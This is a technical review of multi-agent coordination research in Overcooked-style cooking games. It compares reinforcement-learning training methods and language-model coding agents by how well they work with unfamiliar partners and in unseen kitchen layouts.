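The five original Overcooked layouts were chosen to pose different coordination problems. They aren't a random sample, so there is no formula for how close a method's average result on them is to its average over layouts in general. The results do support conclusions about these five layouts, and are best reported separately for each. A failure on any one of them would also disprove a claim that the method works everywhere.

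Even if the five layouts were a random sample, estimates based on them would be very uncertain. The partner gaps of Gessler's ordinary self-play agents average 57 points, but a 95% confidence interval for the average over all such layouts runs from −12 to 126. If two methods were equally good and each layout were a coin flip, one of them would win on all five layouts one time in 16, so winning on all five can't reach the usual 5% threshold in a test that only counts wins.

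Generating 100 kitchens helps less if they share a few floor plans, as Jha's do. Suppose half of the layout variance in the illustrative case comes from the floor plan and half from the arrangement of objects. With 100 kitchens built from five plans, the standard error is about 22 instead of 11, because the results average over only five plans. The analysis should include the floor plan as another random effect.

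Having too few partners can limit precision just as much. With two test partners, as in Zhang's Overcooked experiments, and 100 independent layouts, the standard error in the illustrative case is again about 22, and infinitely many layouts would lower it only to 21. Adding eight partners instead would halve it.

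## Changing the training to test the diagnosis

Measuring the gaps precisely shows where an agent fails but not why. To find the cause, an experimenter can train a second agent with one thing changed and see which gap shrinks. Suppose an agent that practiced in one kitchen with a copy of itself fails with strangers, and the experimenter suspects it needed more varied partners. A second agent can test this diagnosis by practicing in many kitchens, still only with a copy of itself. If it then works well with strangers as well as in new kitchens, the diagnosis was at best incomplete. The two failures were not separate problems, since one change in training reduced both.

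The successful remedy still doesn't identify the exact cause. Training in many kitchens also exposes the agent to more routes, odd situations and mistakes by its copy, and any of these could explain the improvement. A failed remedy is weaker evidence, because the second agent may have learned badly. The experimenter also has to check that the gap shrank because scores with strangers rose, not because the baseline fell.

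### Varying the arrangement and keeping the partner

The clearest example is the small game in which two players must stand on different green squares. Jha and colleagues trained each agent with copies of itself on random arrangements, a method called cross-environment cooperation (CEC). They then paired agents from different training runs and tested them on the standard arrangement, which had been held out of training.

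The CEC agents scored 0.931 there, close to the ideal of 0.955. The ideal is below 1 because even a perfect pair needs three timesteps to reach the right squares. Each timestep subtracts 1 point, and standing on the right squares adds 3, so over 100 timesteps a perfect pair loses 3 points on the way and then gains 2 on each of the other 97, for a total of 191 out of a possible 200. The CEC agents fell short of that by about 4.8 points. Arriving one timestep late loses 3 points, so they lost on average only about one and a half timesteps.

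These agents had never trained with an unfamiliar partner, yet they barely hesitated in an arrangement with two equally good plans. Either they resolved clashes within a few steps, or agents from separate training runs happened to learn the same convention. Pairing them with agents trained by other methods would help determine which explanation is correct.

Jha and colleagues also tried two harder versions of the game. In one, each player saw only a 3 by 3 window around itself instead of the whole grid. In the other, a pair of pink squares also earned the reward, so the standard arrangement had four good plans instead of two. These are the scores with new partners, with dashes for results that appear only in a chart:

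| Version | Test arrangement | CEC | Varied partners | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 0.931 | – | – |
| Original | 100 new ones | 0.966 | – | – |
| Small window | Probably standard | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Two colors | Standard | 0.404 | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| Two colors | New ones | 0.446 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

(The text describes the small-window scores as coming from new environments. That is true of the standard arrangement for the CEC agents, but agents trained with varied partners would probably not have reached 0.61 in an arrangement that was new to them.)

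CEC did best in every version, but adding the second color cut its score by more than half, which Jha and colleagues call a "slight performance reduction". Having more plans gives strangers more ways to clash, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because random arrangements usually make one plan shorter than the others, and the agents did hardly better there than in the standard arrangement. Self-play scores would show whether the agents had learned this version well even with copies of themselves, and they may not have.

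### The same comparison in Overcooked

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues compared CEC with three methods that train in a single layout: plain self-play, fictitious co-play (FCP) and E3T. They trained six agents per method and tested each with agents from other runs of the same method. On the five original layouts, the CEC agents averaged 130.5 points, more than any of the single-layout methods, even though they were the only agents that had not trained there. CEC also scored highest in the 100 generated kitchens, where FCP and E3T scored zero.

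In this experiment, practice in other kitchens prepared agents for unfamiliar partners better than practice with varied partners in the test kitchen. Practice with varied partners did not improve performance in new kitchens. One possible reason for this difference is that changing the kitchen also changes where the partner goes and what it does.

The CEC scores with new partners were still rising when training stopped at 3 billion timesteps. They rose quickly in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, which have little space and few good strategies. They rose more slowly in Counter Circuit, which allows more strategies.

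Some CEC agents got extra self-play in one original layout, which also tests the diagnosis. This practice added only about 3% to their training and no new partners, yet it improved their scores with strangers in that layout. The strangers had the same extra practice, so both players improved. Part of what the CEC agents lost with strangers there must therefore have come from not knowing the kitchen well. Because of the loss of generality described earlier, these fine-tuned agents averaged 41.7 in the 100 generated kitchens.

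Kang and colleagues later ran CEC themselves, along with self-play and FCP, using ten runs per method:

| Layout | Self-play: with copy | Self-play: with strangers | CEC: with copy | CEC: with strangers | FCP: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 | 227 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 283 | 251 | 479 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 | 166 |
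| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 | 140 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 | 107 |

In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept 14% of their score when they played with strangers, while CEC agents kept 86%. In Forced Coordination, the shares were 5% and 72%. With strangers, CEC agents also scored higher than self-play agents in every layout except Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents already coordinate almost perfectly. CEC's baselines are lower, but that alone doesn't explain its smaller gaps.

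FCP beat CEC with unfamiliar partners in four of the five layouts, which contradicts the claim that varied kitchens work better than varied partners. One possible reason for the different result is that Jha and colleagues trained FCP for a hundred times as long. Training that long with the same frozen pool of partners may have made its agents worse with anyone outside it, but neither group tested this. FCP also had the advantage of training in the kitchen where it was tested, so the result doesn't show that varied partners would be better in a new one.

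The better choice also depends on how many kitchen layouts the agent will work in. Kang and colleagues report that training CEC once for all layouts took 44 hours, while training FCP took a little over 3 hours per layout. For about 14 or more layouts, the single CEC run takes less time.

### Adapting to the partner or recognizing the situation

An agent could do better with strangers because it notices what its partner is doing and adjusts, or because it knows how to continue from more situations, whoever caused them. Cross-environment training could produce either result. To separate them, the comparison would need a control agent trained with its copy in one layout but from a wide range of starting states. The state augmentation experiments by Gessler and colleagues suggest that such an agent would recover much of the loss, since their agent doubled its score with strangers in Coordination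 Ring without a change of layout.

Jha and colleagues mapped where agents walked in Counter Circuit. The self-play agents kept to a fixed route and seemed to use at most one pot. The CEC agents covered the floor more evenly and spent the most time next to the pots, onions, plates and serving area. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that even coverage doesn't prove adaptation, since an agent acting at random would show it too. They also describe one CEC agent that could work with both a clockwise and a counterclockwise self-play agent, although those two struggled with each other. This suggests that the CEC agent wasn't tied to one direction, but it may have needed only to step aside and carry on from wherever it ended up.

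Some evidence suggests that CEC agents don't keep track of who they are playing with. Zhang and colleagues used a simple classifier to try to predict a partner's stage of training (early, middle or late) from a CEC agent's internal activity. The classifier failed, although it succeeded with an agent trained by their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). The result covers only one example agent and only the partner's skill, and a CEC agent could still react to what its partner is doing at that moment. During training, a CEC agent's partner is always exactly as skilled as it is, so the agent would gain little from estimating skill.

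An agent without memory can't learn a partner's habits during a game. But when Jha and colleagues removed the memory from their networks, the agents failed to learn even the two-square game, never reaching a positive score. A more informative test would be to train agents with memory and clear it every few timesteps when they play with strangers. If they did as well as they do with their memory intact, their success couldn't depend on what they had learned about the partner earlier in the game.

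### Two attempts to vary both

Jha and colleagues tested whether varying partners as well as kitchens would further improve play with new partners. They combined CEC with E3T, so the agent trained across kitchens with a copy of itself that acted at random half the time. The average score with new partners on the five original layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. In the 100 generated kitchens, the combination scored 58.1, better than the fine-tuned agents but below plain CEC.

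They suggest that combining noisy partners with changing kitchens made learning harder, so the agents needed larger networks and more training. They note that the combined method earned about half as much reward during training as CEC did. But part of that difference was unavoidable, because even a skilled agent will deliver less soup with a partner that wastes half its turns. Testing the agents with the noise switched off would show how much they had learned.

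The amount of noise was probably wrong for many of the kitchens. According to Ruhdorfer and colleagues, the original E3T used 50% random actions in four of the original layouts but none in Forced Coordination, where each cook depends on the other for every soup. About a fifth of the generated kitchens have the Forced Coordination walls, but Jha and colleagues used 50% in all of them. An agent trained this way may learn to do everything itself, which works in many generated kitchens but not where the cooks have to pass things across a counter.

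The CECP method trains with a different kind of partner, a frozen pool of CEC agents. Zhang and colleagues found that CECP scored higher than CEC on the five original layouts and 100 generated ones when paired with agents from other runs. On the original layouts, it also beat self-play, FCP and three other methods that had trained separately in each layout, and it scored highest with human proxies. The test kitchens came from Jha's generator, so the result doesn't extend to new wall plans.

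The two attempts differed in several ways:

| | CEC with E3T | CECP |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | The agent's current copy, with half its actions random | Frozen snapshots of six separately trained agents |
| What varies between partners | Little, apart from the random actions | Habits and skill |
| What the agent learns to predict | The partner's next action | The next state of the kitchen |
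| Result with new partners | Far below CEC on the original layouts | Above CEC |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize CECP's prediction of the next state. The network compresses what it has seen so far into an internal summary, which it uses both to choose an action and to make this prediction. A good prediction has to account for the partner's move, so training favors a summary that contains information about the partner.

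Removing prediction clearly lowered scores throughout training, which shows that prediction helps CECP, but not that it explains why CECP succeeded where the earlier combination failed. E3T also includes prediction, and much of what its agents had to predict was random. The ablation doesn't compare CECP without prediction to CEC, so it's unclear whether the partner pool alone would improve on CEC. It also doesn't test CEC with prediction added and self-play kept. Those two comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from the pool, how much comes from prediction, and whether each depends on the other.

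A noisy copy of the agent and a pool of partners also differ in how much they help a beginner. A new CECP agent has some skilled partners from its first game, so it can receive a reward for contributing one onion before it can make a soup. In self-play, both cooks start as beginners. But training with the pool takes 21 billion timesteps, seven times as many as training one CEC agent, because the six partners and the final agent each train for 3 billion.

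The strongest evidence that CECP agents adapt comes from comparing their actions in identical states. Zhang and colleagues recorded 8,000 games with partners at different stages of training and selected states that an agent had reached more than ten times with each kind of partner. They then measured how strongly the agent's next action was associated with the partner's stage. In all five original layouts, the association was stronger than when they shuffled the partner labels (p < 0.001). In one Cramped Room situation, the agent was more likely to move away from a beginner. Wider state coverage can't easily explain these differences, because the visible state is the same and only the earlier part of the game differs.

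### Choosing the partner and the kitchen together

CECP picks partners and kitchens independently, which wastes practice if most combinations are too easy or impossible. Other methods look for useful combinations. One of the first was *MAESTRO* (2023), designed for competitive games. It keeps a growing set of opponents at various skill levels and a separate list of environments for each opponent, because a racetrack, for example, can be easy against one opponent and hard against another.

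*MAESTRO* selects combinations by regret, the difference between the score the agent got and the best it could have got. In the notation used for the test scores, with $B(\rho)$ as the stored environments for opponent $\rho$, it favors

$$\arg\max_{\rho}\; \max_{m \in B(\rho)} \text{regret}(\rho, m)$$

You and colleagues adapted this to Overcooked but replaced high regret with a low team score:

$$\arg\min_{\rho}\; \min_{m \in B(\rho)} S(\pi, \rho, m)$$

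Their agent trained on 6,000 generated kitchens with up to eight earlier versions of itself, and the method kept the 1,000 lowest-scoring kitchens for each version. They then tested the agent with a human proxy on five unseen layouts, and it scored higher on all five than MAESTRO, Robust PLR (a version of Prioritized Level Replay) and domain randomization.

You et al. argue that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it was designed for opponents. This argument isn't entirely convincing. If an agent and its partner score 40 where a better teammate would have scored 200, the regret is high, and the agent should practice this kind of combination. The low score alone isn't enough to tell this case from a kitchen where 40 is the best possible score.

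The problem may instead be how these methods estimate regret. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the versions in this experiment estimated regret from how far the results exceeded the agent's own predictions. An agent that always fails and expects to fail never exceeds its predictions, so its estimated regret is low even if it could do much better. This would fit what happened in training, where *MAESTRO*'s stored kitchens became easier over time and those of the new method became harder.

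Changing the selection rule also improved Robust PLR, which trains an agent only with copies of itself. At least some of the gain therefore came from choosing harder kitchens, and the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of partner added. You et al. acknowledge that their method can select combinations of kitchen and partner that are too hard to learn from, and that earlier versions of one agent don't provide very different strategies.

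Choosing the hardest cases works only if something limits how hard they can get. In You's study, the kitchens had all passed a solvability check, and the partners had all learned to cook to some extent. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried the same rule without such limits, it selected almost entirely random partners and unsolvable kitchens, and learning stalled.

Their own method, Unsupervised Partner Design, therefore selects partners of intermediate difficulty. It makes partners the way E3T does, but the share of random actions ranges from 0 to 100%. Some partners also get a persistent bias, such as a tendency to move left. The method generates 8,192 partners, plays ten games with each, and trains the agent with the 512 whose scores vary most across those games. If every game with a partner succeeds or every game fails, the scores don't vary and the agent probably has little to learn from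 that partner.

In single layouts, this method averaged 94.4 points with a varied set of test partners, compared with 76.8 for E3T. Picking the generated partners at random gave 90.0, so most of the improvement came from more varied partners and only a little from selecting them. The selection was still sensible. It chose partners that acted less randomly in Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, where coordination is harder, and more randomly in the other two layouts. This is further reason to doubt that one noise level could have suited all of Jha's kitchens.

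The joint version generates a kitchen along with each partner. Since some kitchens yield much more soup than others, it divides the variance by the square of the average score:

$$\ell = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\operatorname{Mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)^2}$$

As a side effect, this adjustment makes the joint version favor combinations where success is rare but possible over ones of intermediate difficulty. Suppose each game ends with either one soup or none, and the team succeeds with probability $p$. The plain variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is largest when the team succeeds half the time. But the adjusted score is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 for a team that succeeds half the time and 9 for a team that succeeds in one game out of ten.

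Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested it on a smaller version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, with 5 by 5 kitchens and a billion timesteps of training. All methods played with the same kinds of unfamiliar partners in three held-out layouts:

| Training | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random kitchens, own copy (CEC) | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 23.9 |
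| Selected kitchens, partner 50% random | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 44.0 |
| Random kitchens, random choice of partner | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| Kitchen and partner selected together | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 | 58.9 |

(The averages are as published. Three of them differ by up to 0.9 from the averages of the layout scores.)

Here, adding varied partners to random kitchens doubled the score, whereas adding noisy partners in Jha's experiment cut it by more than three quarters. The test partners probably explain part of the contradiction. Jha and colleagues paired each agent with others trained by the same method, so a method that produced weak cooks also gave them weak partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues used a fixed set that included programs doing only part of the job and players that acted at random or never moved. An agent trained with unreliable partners has an advantage with such a set, while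 one trained only with its own copy may wait for help that never comes. Noise again lowered performance in Forced Coordination, where CEC beat both methods that used noisy partners without joint selection.

CEC also had a harder task here than in Jha's study. It trained on random kitchens instead of arrangements of the five original floor plans, and its training reward dropped near the end. The result suggests that CEC's better scores elsewhere depended on training kitchens that resembled the test kitchens, though it doesn't contradict those scores.

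Selecting kitchens and partners together added 9 points over choosing both at random. That difference is nearly three times its standard error with six runs per method, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Moving from CEC to random partners added 26 points, so variety accounted for more of the gain than selection did, as in the single-layout experiment. Pairing an idle or random player with the same test partners would show how much of the soup was the partners' work, especially in Cramped Room.

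These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. The version presented at ICML in 2026 adds a foraging game and again reports strong results. In October 2026, the team changed some defaults in its public code that hadn't matched the paper, so anyone who ran the earlier code without changing them may have tested a slightly different method.

### Changing the environment only for the partner

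State blocking, the method from Kang and colleagues, gets varied partners by changing the environment, but in a way the agent under test never experiences directly. It trains two policies at once. The first plays with copies of itself and loses points for getting close to a designated state, such as standing in a particular corridor while carrying an onion. Its reward is

$$\tilde{r} = r - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s}} \frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

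where $r$ is the normal reward, $s'$ is the state the team has just reached, each $\tilde{s}$ is a blocked state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Blocking one corridor pushes the team to take another, and blocking a different state produces a different habit. The policy receives the list of blocked states as input, so a single network can play many different partners.

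The second policy, the agent under test, plays for the normal reward and doesn't know which states are blocked. It plays half the time with a copy of itself and the other half with one of these partners. Blocking an essential state, such as the only place to pick up a plate, would make the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the score and gradually blocks the most damaging ones less often.

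The results with strangers are the best in this group of studies. In the game where four agents must reach four different goals, state blocking scored 957 with agents from other runs, compared with 236 for FCP and 77 for self-play. In Overcooked it scored highest with strangers in four of the five layouts and came within 6 points of self-play in Asymmetric Advantages. An ablation in Counter Circuit shows where the improvement comes from:

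| Version | Score with strangers |
|---|---|
| Full method | 168 |
| Without predicting the partner's action | 142 |
| Penalty only for reaching the exact state | 123 |
| Blocked states chosen with equal probability | 119 |
| Without its own copy as a partner | 69 |
| Without the blocked partners | 38 |

Without the blocked partners, the agent does about as well as ordinary self-play, which scored 32. The agent also needs to train with a copy of itself, perhaps because partners that always avoid something never show it the most efficient way to cook.

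The comparison with other methods somewhat favors state blocking. Kang and colleagues chose the penalty size and the number of blocked states separately for each layout, based on experiments that measured scores with strangers, while the other methods mostly used their published settings. In Coordination Ring, state blocking scored 316 and the next best method, CEC, scored 175, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

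State blocking also makes it harder to classify training methods as varying either the partner or the environment. The penalties change the partner's task, but the agent under test sees only a partner with different habits in the same kitchen. This separates the effect of varied partner behavior from the effect of seeing different environments, which cross-environment training combines. Much of the benefit for working with unfamiliar partners can come from the varied behavior that different environments produce, even if the agent never sees those environments.

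That benefit may not extend to new kitchens. The agent learns to cope with partners who take unusual routes, but the pot is always in the same place, and Kang and colleagues tested it only in the layouts where it had trained. Running the same agents in Jha's 100 generated kitchens would show whether practice with many routes through one kitchen helps in another, though FCP's score of zero there suggests that it won't.

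## Testing language models that write or act as teammates

An experimenter can list every kitchen and partner encountered by an agent trained from scratch through trial and error, but can't do this for a language model. The model's training text may include the paper that introduced a benchmark, the benchmark's code or a discussion of which strategies work, so any layout published before its training ended could be familiar. The experimenter can also describe a new kitchen in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to find the pot by trial and error.

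Some researchers have the language model choose each action during the game, while others have it write a program beforehand that plays without the model.

### Programs written in two hours

Chirra and colleagues tested coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. In each run, the agent has up to two hours to write and revise a program for one layout of the game. It starts in a fresh workspace with a description of the game, a program template and a tool that plays test games. It has no access to the simulator's source code or the internet. The agent is instructed to write a program that works well with partners from independent runs, but the tool only tests the program with a copy of that same program.

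Each model did this six times per layout, with a differently worded prompt each time. Chirra and colleagues then paired programs from different runs and compared them with the scores that Gessler's group had published for OvercookedV2, the version of the game that hides the recipe from one cook. These are the average scores with partners from other runs:

| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Demo Cook, wide | Grounded, simple | Grounded, ring | Test-Time, simple | Test-Time, wide |
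|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | 40 | −55 | −12 | −81 | −30 |
| State augmentation | 112 | 60 | −17 | −16 | −55 | −12 |
| Other-Play | 47 | 62 | 4 | −9 | −3 | −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1 | 13 | 46 | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 174 | 162 | 129 | 133 | 155 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 197 | 193 | 130 | 130 | 168 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 191 | 211 | 137 | 150 | 155 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 | 203 | 134 | 130 | 172 | 218 |

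All four language models beat every published baseline on every layout. When paired with strangers, GPT-6 Astra's programs lost at most 7 points in five layouts and 37 in the sixth, the wide Test-Time layout, where Claude Opus 5's programs lost 89. Fictitious co-play is a weak comparison because its agents scored only 22 to 95 even with copies of themselves. The self-play agents could cook about as well as the programs, so their losses are better evidence of a coordination problem that the programs avoided.

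Some of the programs learn a partner's habits during the game. In the simple Test-Time layout, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs records which ingredient its partner adds after each signal. It reuses signals that worked and tries others when the partner does nothing. An agent in ordinary self-play has little need to learn this, because its partner is a copy of itself that already reads the signals correctly.

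The feedback also went beyond self-play. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 in effect built itself a small partner pool by writing several alternative partners that read signals in different ways. It found that some of them misread its signals, so it changed its program to switch signals when a partner seemed confused.

The instructions also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between those scores and their scores with unfamiliar partners. Experimenters should therefore publish the instructions along with the scores.

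Programs from different models also worked together, and their scores exceeded the best published baseline on every layout. GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

### Checking what the models already knew

Chirra and colleagues quizzed four of the models on OvercookedV2 to find out how much they might have read about it. The models had to name the six layouts, describe the coordination problem in each, draw each map, and give details of the rules. Another language model graded the answers.

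GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the layouts and scored zero on both the coordination problems and the maps. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six every time, although no model drew any map exactly. Yet GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 170 points with strangers across the six layouts, compared with 176 for Claude Fable 5.1's. Recalling the benchmark doesn't seem to have affected these scores much.

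The quiz can't rule out prior knowledge, because a model that fails to recall a layout might still recognize it from a description. It also leaves out general knowledge, such as the idea that a signal with a fixed meaning is safer than an improvised one. A layout that didn't exist when the model was trained is a better test. Chirra and colleagues made two, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which present several coordination problems at once:

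| Method | Block Grid: own copy | Block Grid: strangers | Pipeline Cook: own copy | Pipeline Cook: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 45 | 64 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

When paired with strangers, the three strongest models scored at least twice as much as the self-play agents. In Block Grid, however, self-play training produced the best team when agents were paired with copies of themselves, so the programs' advantage there is in coordination rather than cooking. Memorized solutions can't explain these results, but the game's rules were the same as in the published layouts, so the models could still have benefited from having read about the game.

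### Testing the writer or testing the program

A coding agent that writes a new program for each layout may generalize well even if none of its programs would work anywhere else. Let $W(m)$ be the program that a model writes for layout $m$. Chirra and colleagues measured

$$S(W(m), \rho, m)$$

which tests whether the writer can deal with different layouts. Testing whether a program can do so means writing it for one layout, $m_0$, and moving it unchanged to another:

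$$S(W(m_0), \rho, m)$$

The four conditions are different in each case:

| Partner and layout | New program for each layout | One unchanged program |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | The program's copy, in a layout the model has probably read about | The program's copy, in its original layout |
| Novel partner | A program from an independent run, in that same layout | A program from an independent run, in the original layout |
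| Novel layout | The copy of a program written for an unpublished layout | The program's copy, in another layout |
| Both novel | An independent program for the unpublished layout | An independent program written for the other layout |

In the bottom right condition, the partner needs a program written for the new layout. Otherwise both players may get lost, as self-play agents do in unfamiliar kitchens.

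The published scores are enough to fill in all four conditions for the writer. These are averages over the six published layouts and the two new ones:

| Method | Published: own copy | Published: strangers | New: own copy | New: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 171 | −17 | 85 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 78 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 78 | 70 |

Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored about 9 points lower with unfamiliar partners in both sets of layouts. As a share of the score, this loss rose from 5% to 11% in the new layouts, but two new layouts are too few to tell whether the increase is real.

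The drop of about 100 points from published to new layouts mostly reflects how much soup the kitchens yield. Dividing each score by that of self-play agents trained in the same layouts gives a fairer comparison. On that scale, Claude Fable 5.1's programs fell from 1.08 to 0.92 when paired with their own copies, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 1.05 to 0.91. This comparison is still rough because the self-play agents for the published and new layouts came from different studies. The drops are almost the same, although only one of the models could name the published layouts, so harder kitchens are a more likely cause than the loss of memorized solutions.

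Even when a layout is new, the coding agent has already run test games in it before the final program plays there. A stricter test gives the model one attempt and no test games. Chirra and colleagues tried this in the six published layouts. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 152 points with unfamiliar partners, still above every published baseline in each layout, while those of GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged below zero. Repeating the single-attempt test in Block Grid and Pipeline Cook would prevent the model from relying on either test games or published solutions.

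Chirra and colleagues didn't test any program on another layout, where many would probably fail. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs signals a recipe by standing in row 4, column 1 and facing left. In a mirrored kitchen, that position could be on the wrong side. Such a failure would show that the program depends on its layout, but the model might still write a good program for the mirrored kitchen if asked.

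Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, did move programs between layouts. In their method, Co-π-tree, GPT-4o writes if-then rules that predict the partner's next job and choose one for the agent. The researchers developed the rules in one of the original Overcooked layouts and used them unchanged in the others. To compare layouts, they divided the transferred rules' score in each layout by the score of rules developed there.

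The rules kept most of their performance in many of the new layouts, and some did as well as or better than rules developed in those layouts. The transferred rules did worse in Forced Coordination. Self-play agents transferred poorly, and some couldn't run because the new map didn't fit their input. ProAgent, which has a language model reason about each layout during the game, transferred best.

This result is easy to overstate because the rules only select a job, such as "pick up an onion", and a separate program finds a reachable onion and walks there. The self-play agents had to learn both job selection and navigation. The experiment shows that rules for dividing work can carry over to another kitchen when something else handles navigation. A fairer control would give the self-play agents the same navigation program and have them choose only the jobs.

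### How unfamiliar are independently written partners?

Two coding agents can work in separate sessions and still have been trained on much of the same text. If both tend to break ties the same way, their programs will coordinate without either having to adapt. Rewording the prompts doesn't remove this overlap, and using another company's model removes only part of it.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of this with older models. In one small game with two equally good but incompatible codes, programs from separate runs almost always matched because they paired A with 1 and C with 2. Reinforcement learning agents, which can't use the order of the alphabet, would have to choose a safer option with a lower reward.

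However, shared text didn't always produce agreement. In the cat-and-dog game, where one player can use a light to signal which animal it sees, some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". Hayler and colleagues also told models that their partner was an identical copy. With this hint, GPT-5.2 made the safe choice of removing the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals, so its partner couldn't tell which one it had seen.

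Experiments with models that talk to each other also show that a model coordinates more easily, but not perfectly, with a copy of itself. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two models partial maps of the same maze and had them agree on every move. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both players used the same model. Even so, in one game two copies of Grok 3 had trouble because one gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first.

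Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared pretraining may help their programs coordinate, but they argue that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they work with strangers. This is a good answer if the programs will work with people or other language models, which will share that background in practice too. It doesn't show how the programs would do with a partner that lacks this background, and in OvercookedV2 they played only with programs from other language models.

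Chirra and colleagues tested other kinds of partners in the card game Hanabi. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 19.5 out of 25 with programs from other runs and 19.3 with bots trained on records of human games. They scored 14.9 with a bot that follows conventions published by a community of players, and 20.3 when the model received a description of those conventions. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which do well with one another, scored only 5.2 with the same bot. Language models therefore seem to cope with a wider range of partners, although text about Hanabi in their training data probably helped. In a quiz on these conventions, the four models tested earned 83% to 89% of the points.

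An experimenter could measure the effect of shared text more directly by giving the two writers different descriptions of the same kitchen. One might get the original map and ingredient names, and the other a mirrored map with the names swapped, with software translating between the two versions during the game. If the programs still worked together, they couldn't be relying on a shared preference for a particular name or side. Hayler and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test with single models. Replacing "on" and "off" with red and blue, or translating the game into German, changed how often some models removed the barrier, even though the rewards stayed the same.

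### Models that choose each action

In the *DuoCook* benchmark, one model controls both cooks using pictures of the kitchen. The benchmark has 20 fixed maps, including some with shared equipment, moving floors or separate work areas. GPT-6 Astra completed 35% of the orders and delivered at least one correct dish on 18 maps. A scripted player that could read the exact locations of the stations completed 21%, and the weakest of the five models completed 7.5%.

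The partner in *DuoCook* never changes, because the same model controls both cooks. It decides for each cook in a separate call that includes the other cook's current task. The maps come from commercial Overcooked levels, which the models may have seen in pictures or guides, and the benchmark doesn't separate familiar maps from novel ones. A low score may also have nothing to do with coordination, since 15% to 50% of the models' commands specified the wrong place or an impossible action.

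The maze experiment by Davidson and colleagues separates skill from collaboration more cleanly. Before pairing the 32 models, the researchers tested each one alone, first with the complete maze and then with the two partial maps. Most did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone with the same two maps, so being unable to solve the maze can't be the only cause of the loss. However, every maze was new, so there was no familiar environment to compare with.

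*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) tests every combination of three maps and four versions of a teammate's behavior in a four-player cooking game, so it can show whether a disruptive teammate does more damage in a cramped kitchen than in a ring-shaped one. But all the players use the same model, and the study doesn't separate familiar maps or partners from novel ones. *NestRL* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 with held-out partners that adapt to it, and gives the model summaries of earlier games. From the second game on, its score measures learning about a partner as well as coordination at a first meeting.

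The studies leave different parts of the two-by-two test unfilled:

| Study | Partners | Environments | Main missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | Copies, other runs and other models | Six published layouts and two new ones | An unchanged program in another layout |
| Zhang and colleagues (Co-π-tree) | Held-out agents and people | Five layouts, with rules moved between them | Familiar and novel partners compared after the move |
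| *DuoCook* | Always the same model | 20 fixed maps | Any novel partner |
| Davidson and colleagues | Copies and other models | New random mazes | Familiar mazes |
| *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* | Four teammate conditions, one model | Three maps | Familiar against novel, for either factor |

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) comes closer to the design that language-model benchmarks need. It tests agents separately with unseen teammates and on unseen OvercookedV2 layouts, although the agents learn from records of play instead of text.

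*DuoCook* would need only modest changes to do something similar. Each cook already has its own calls, so a different model could control the second cook. Mirrored copies of the 20 maps would be equally difficult, and the models are less likely to have seen them. Each pair would also need to play several games per map, because the published results use only one.
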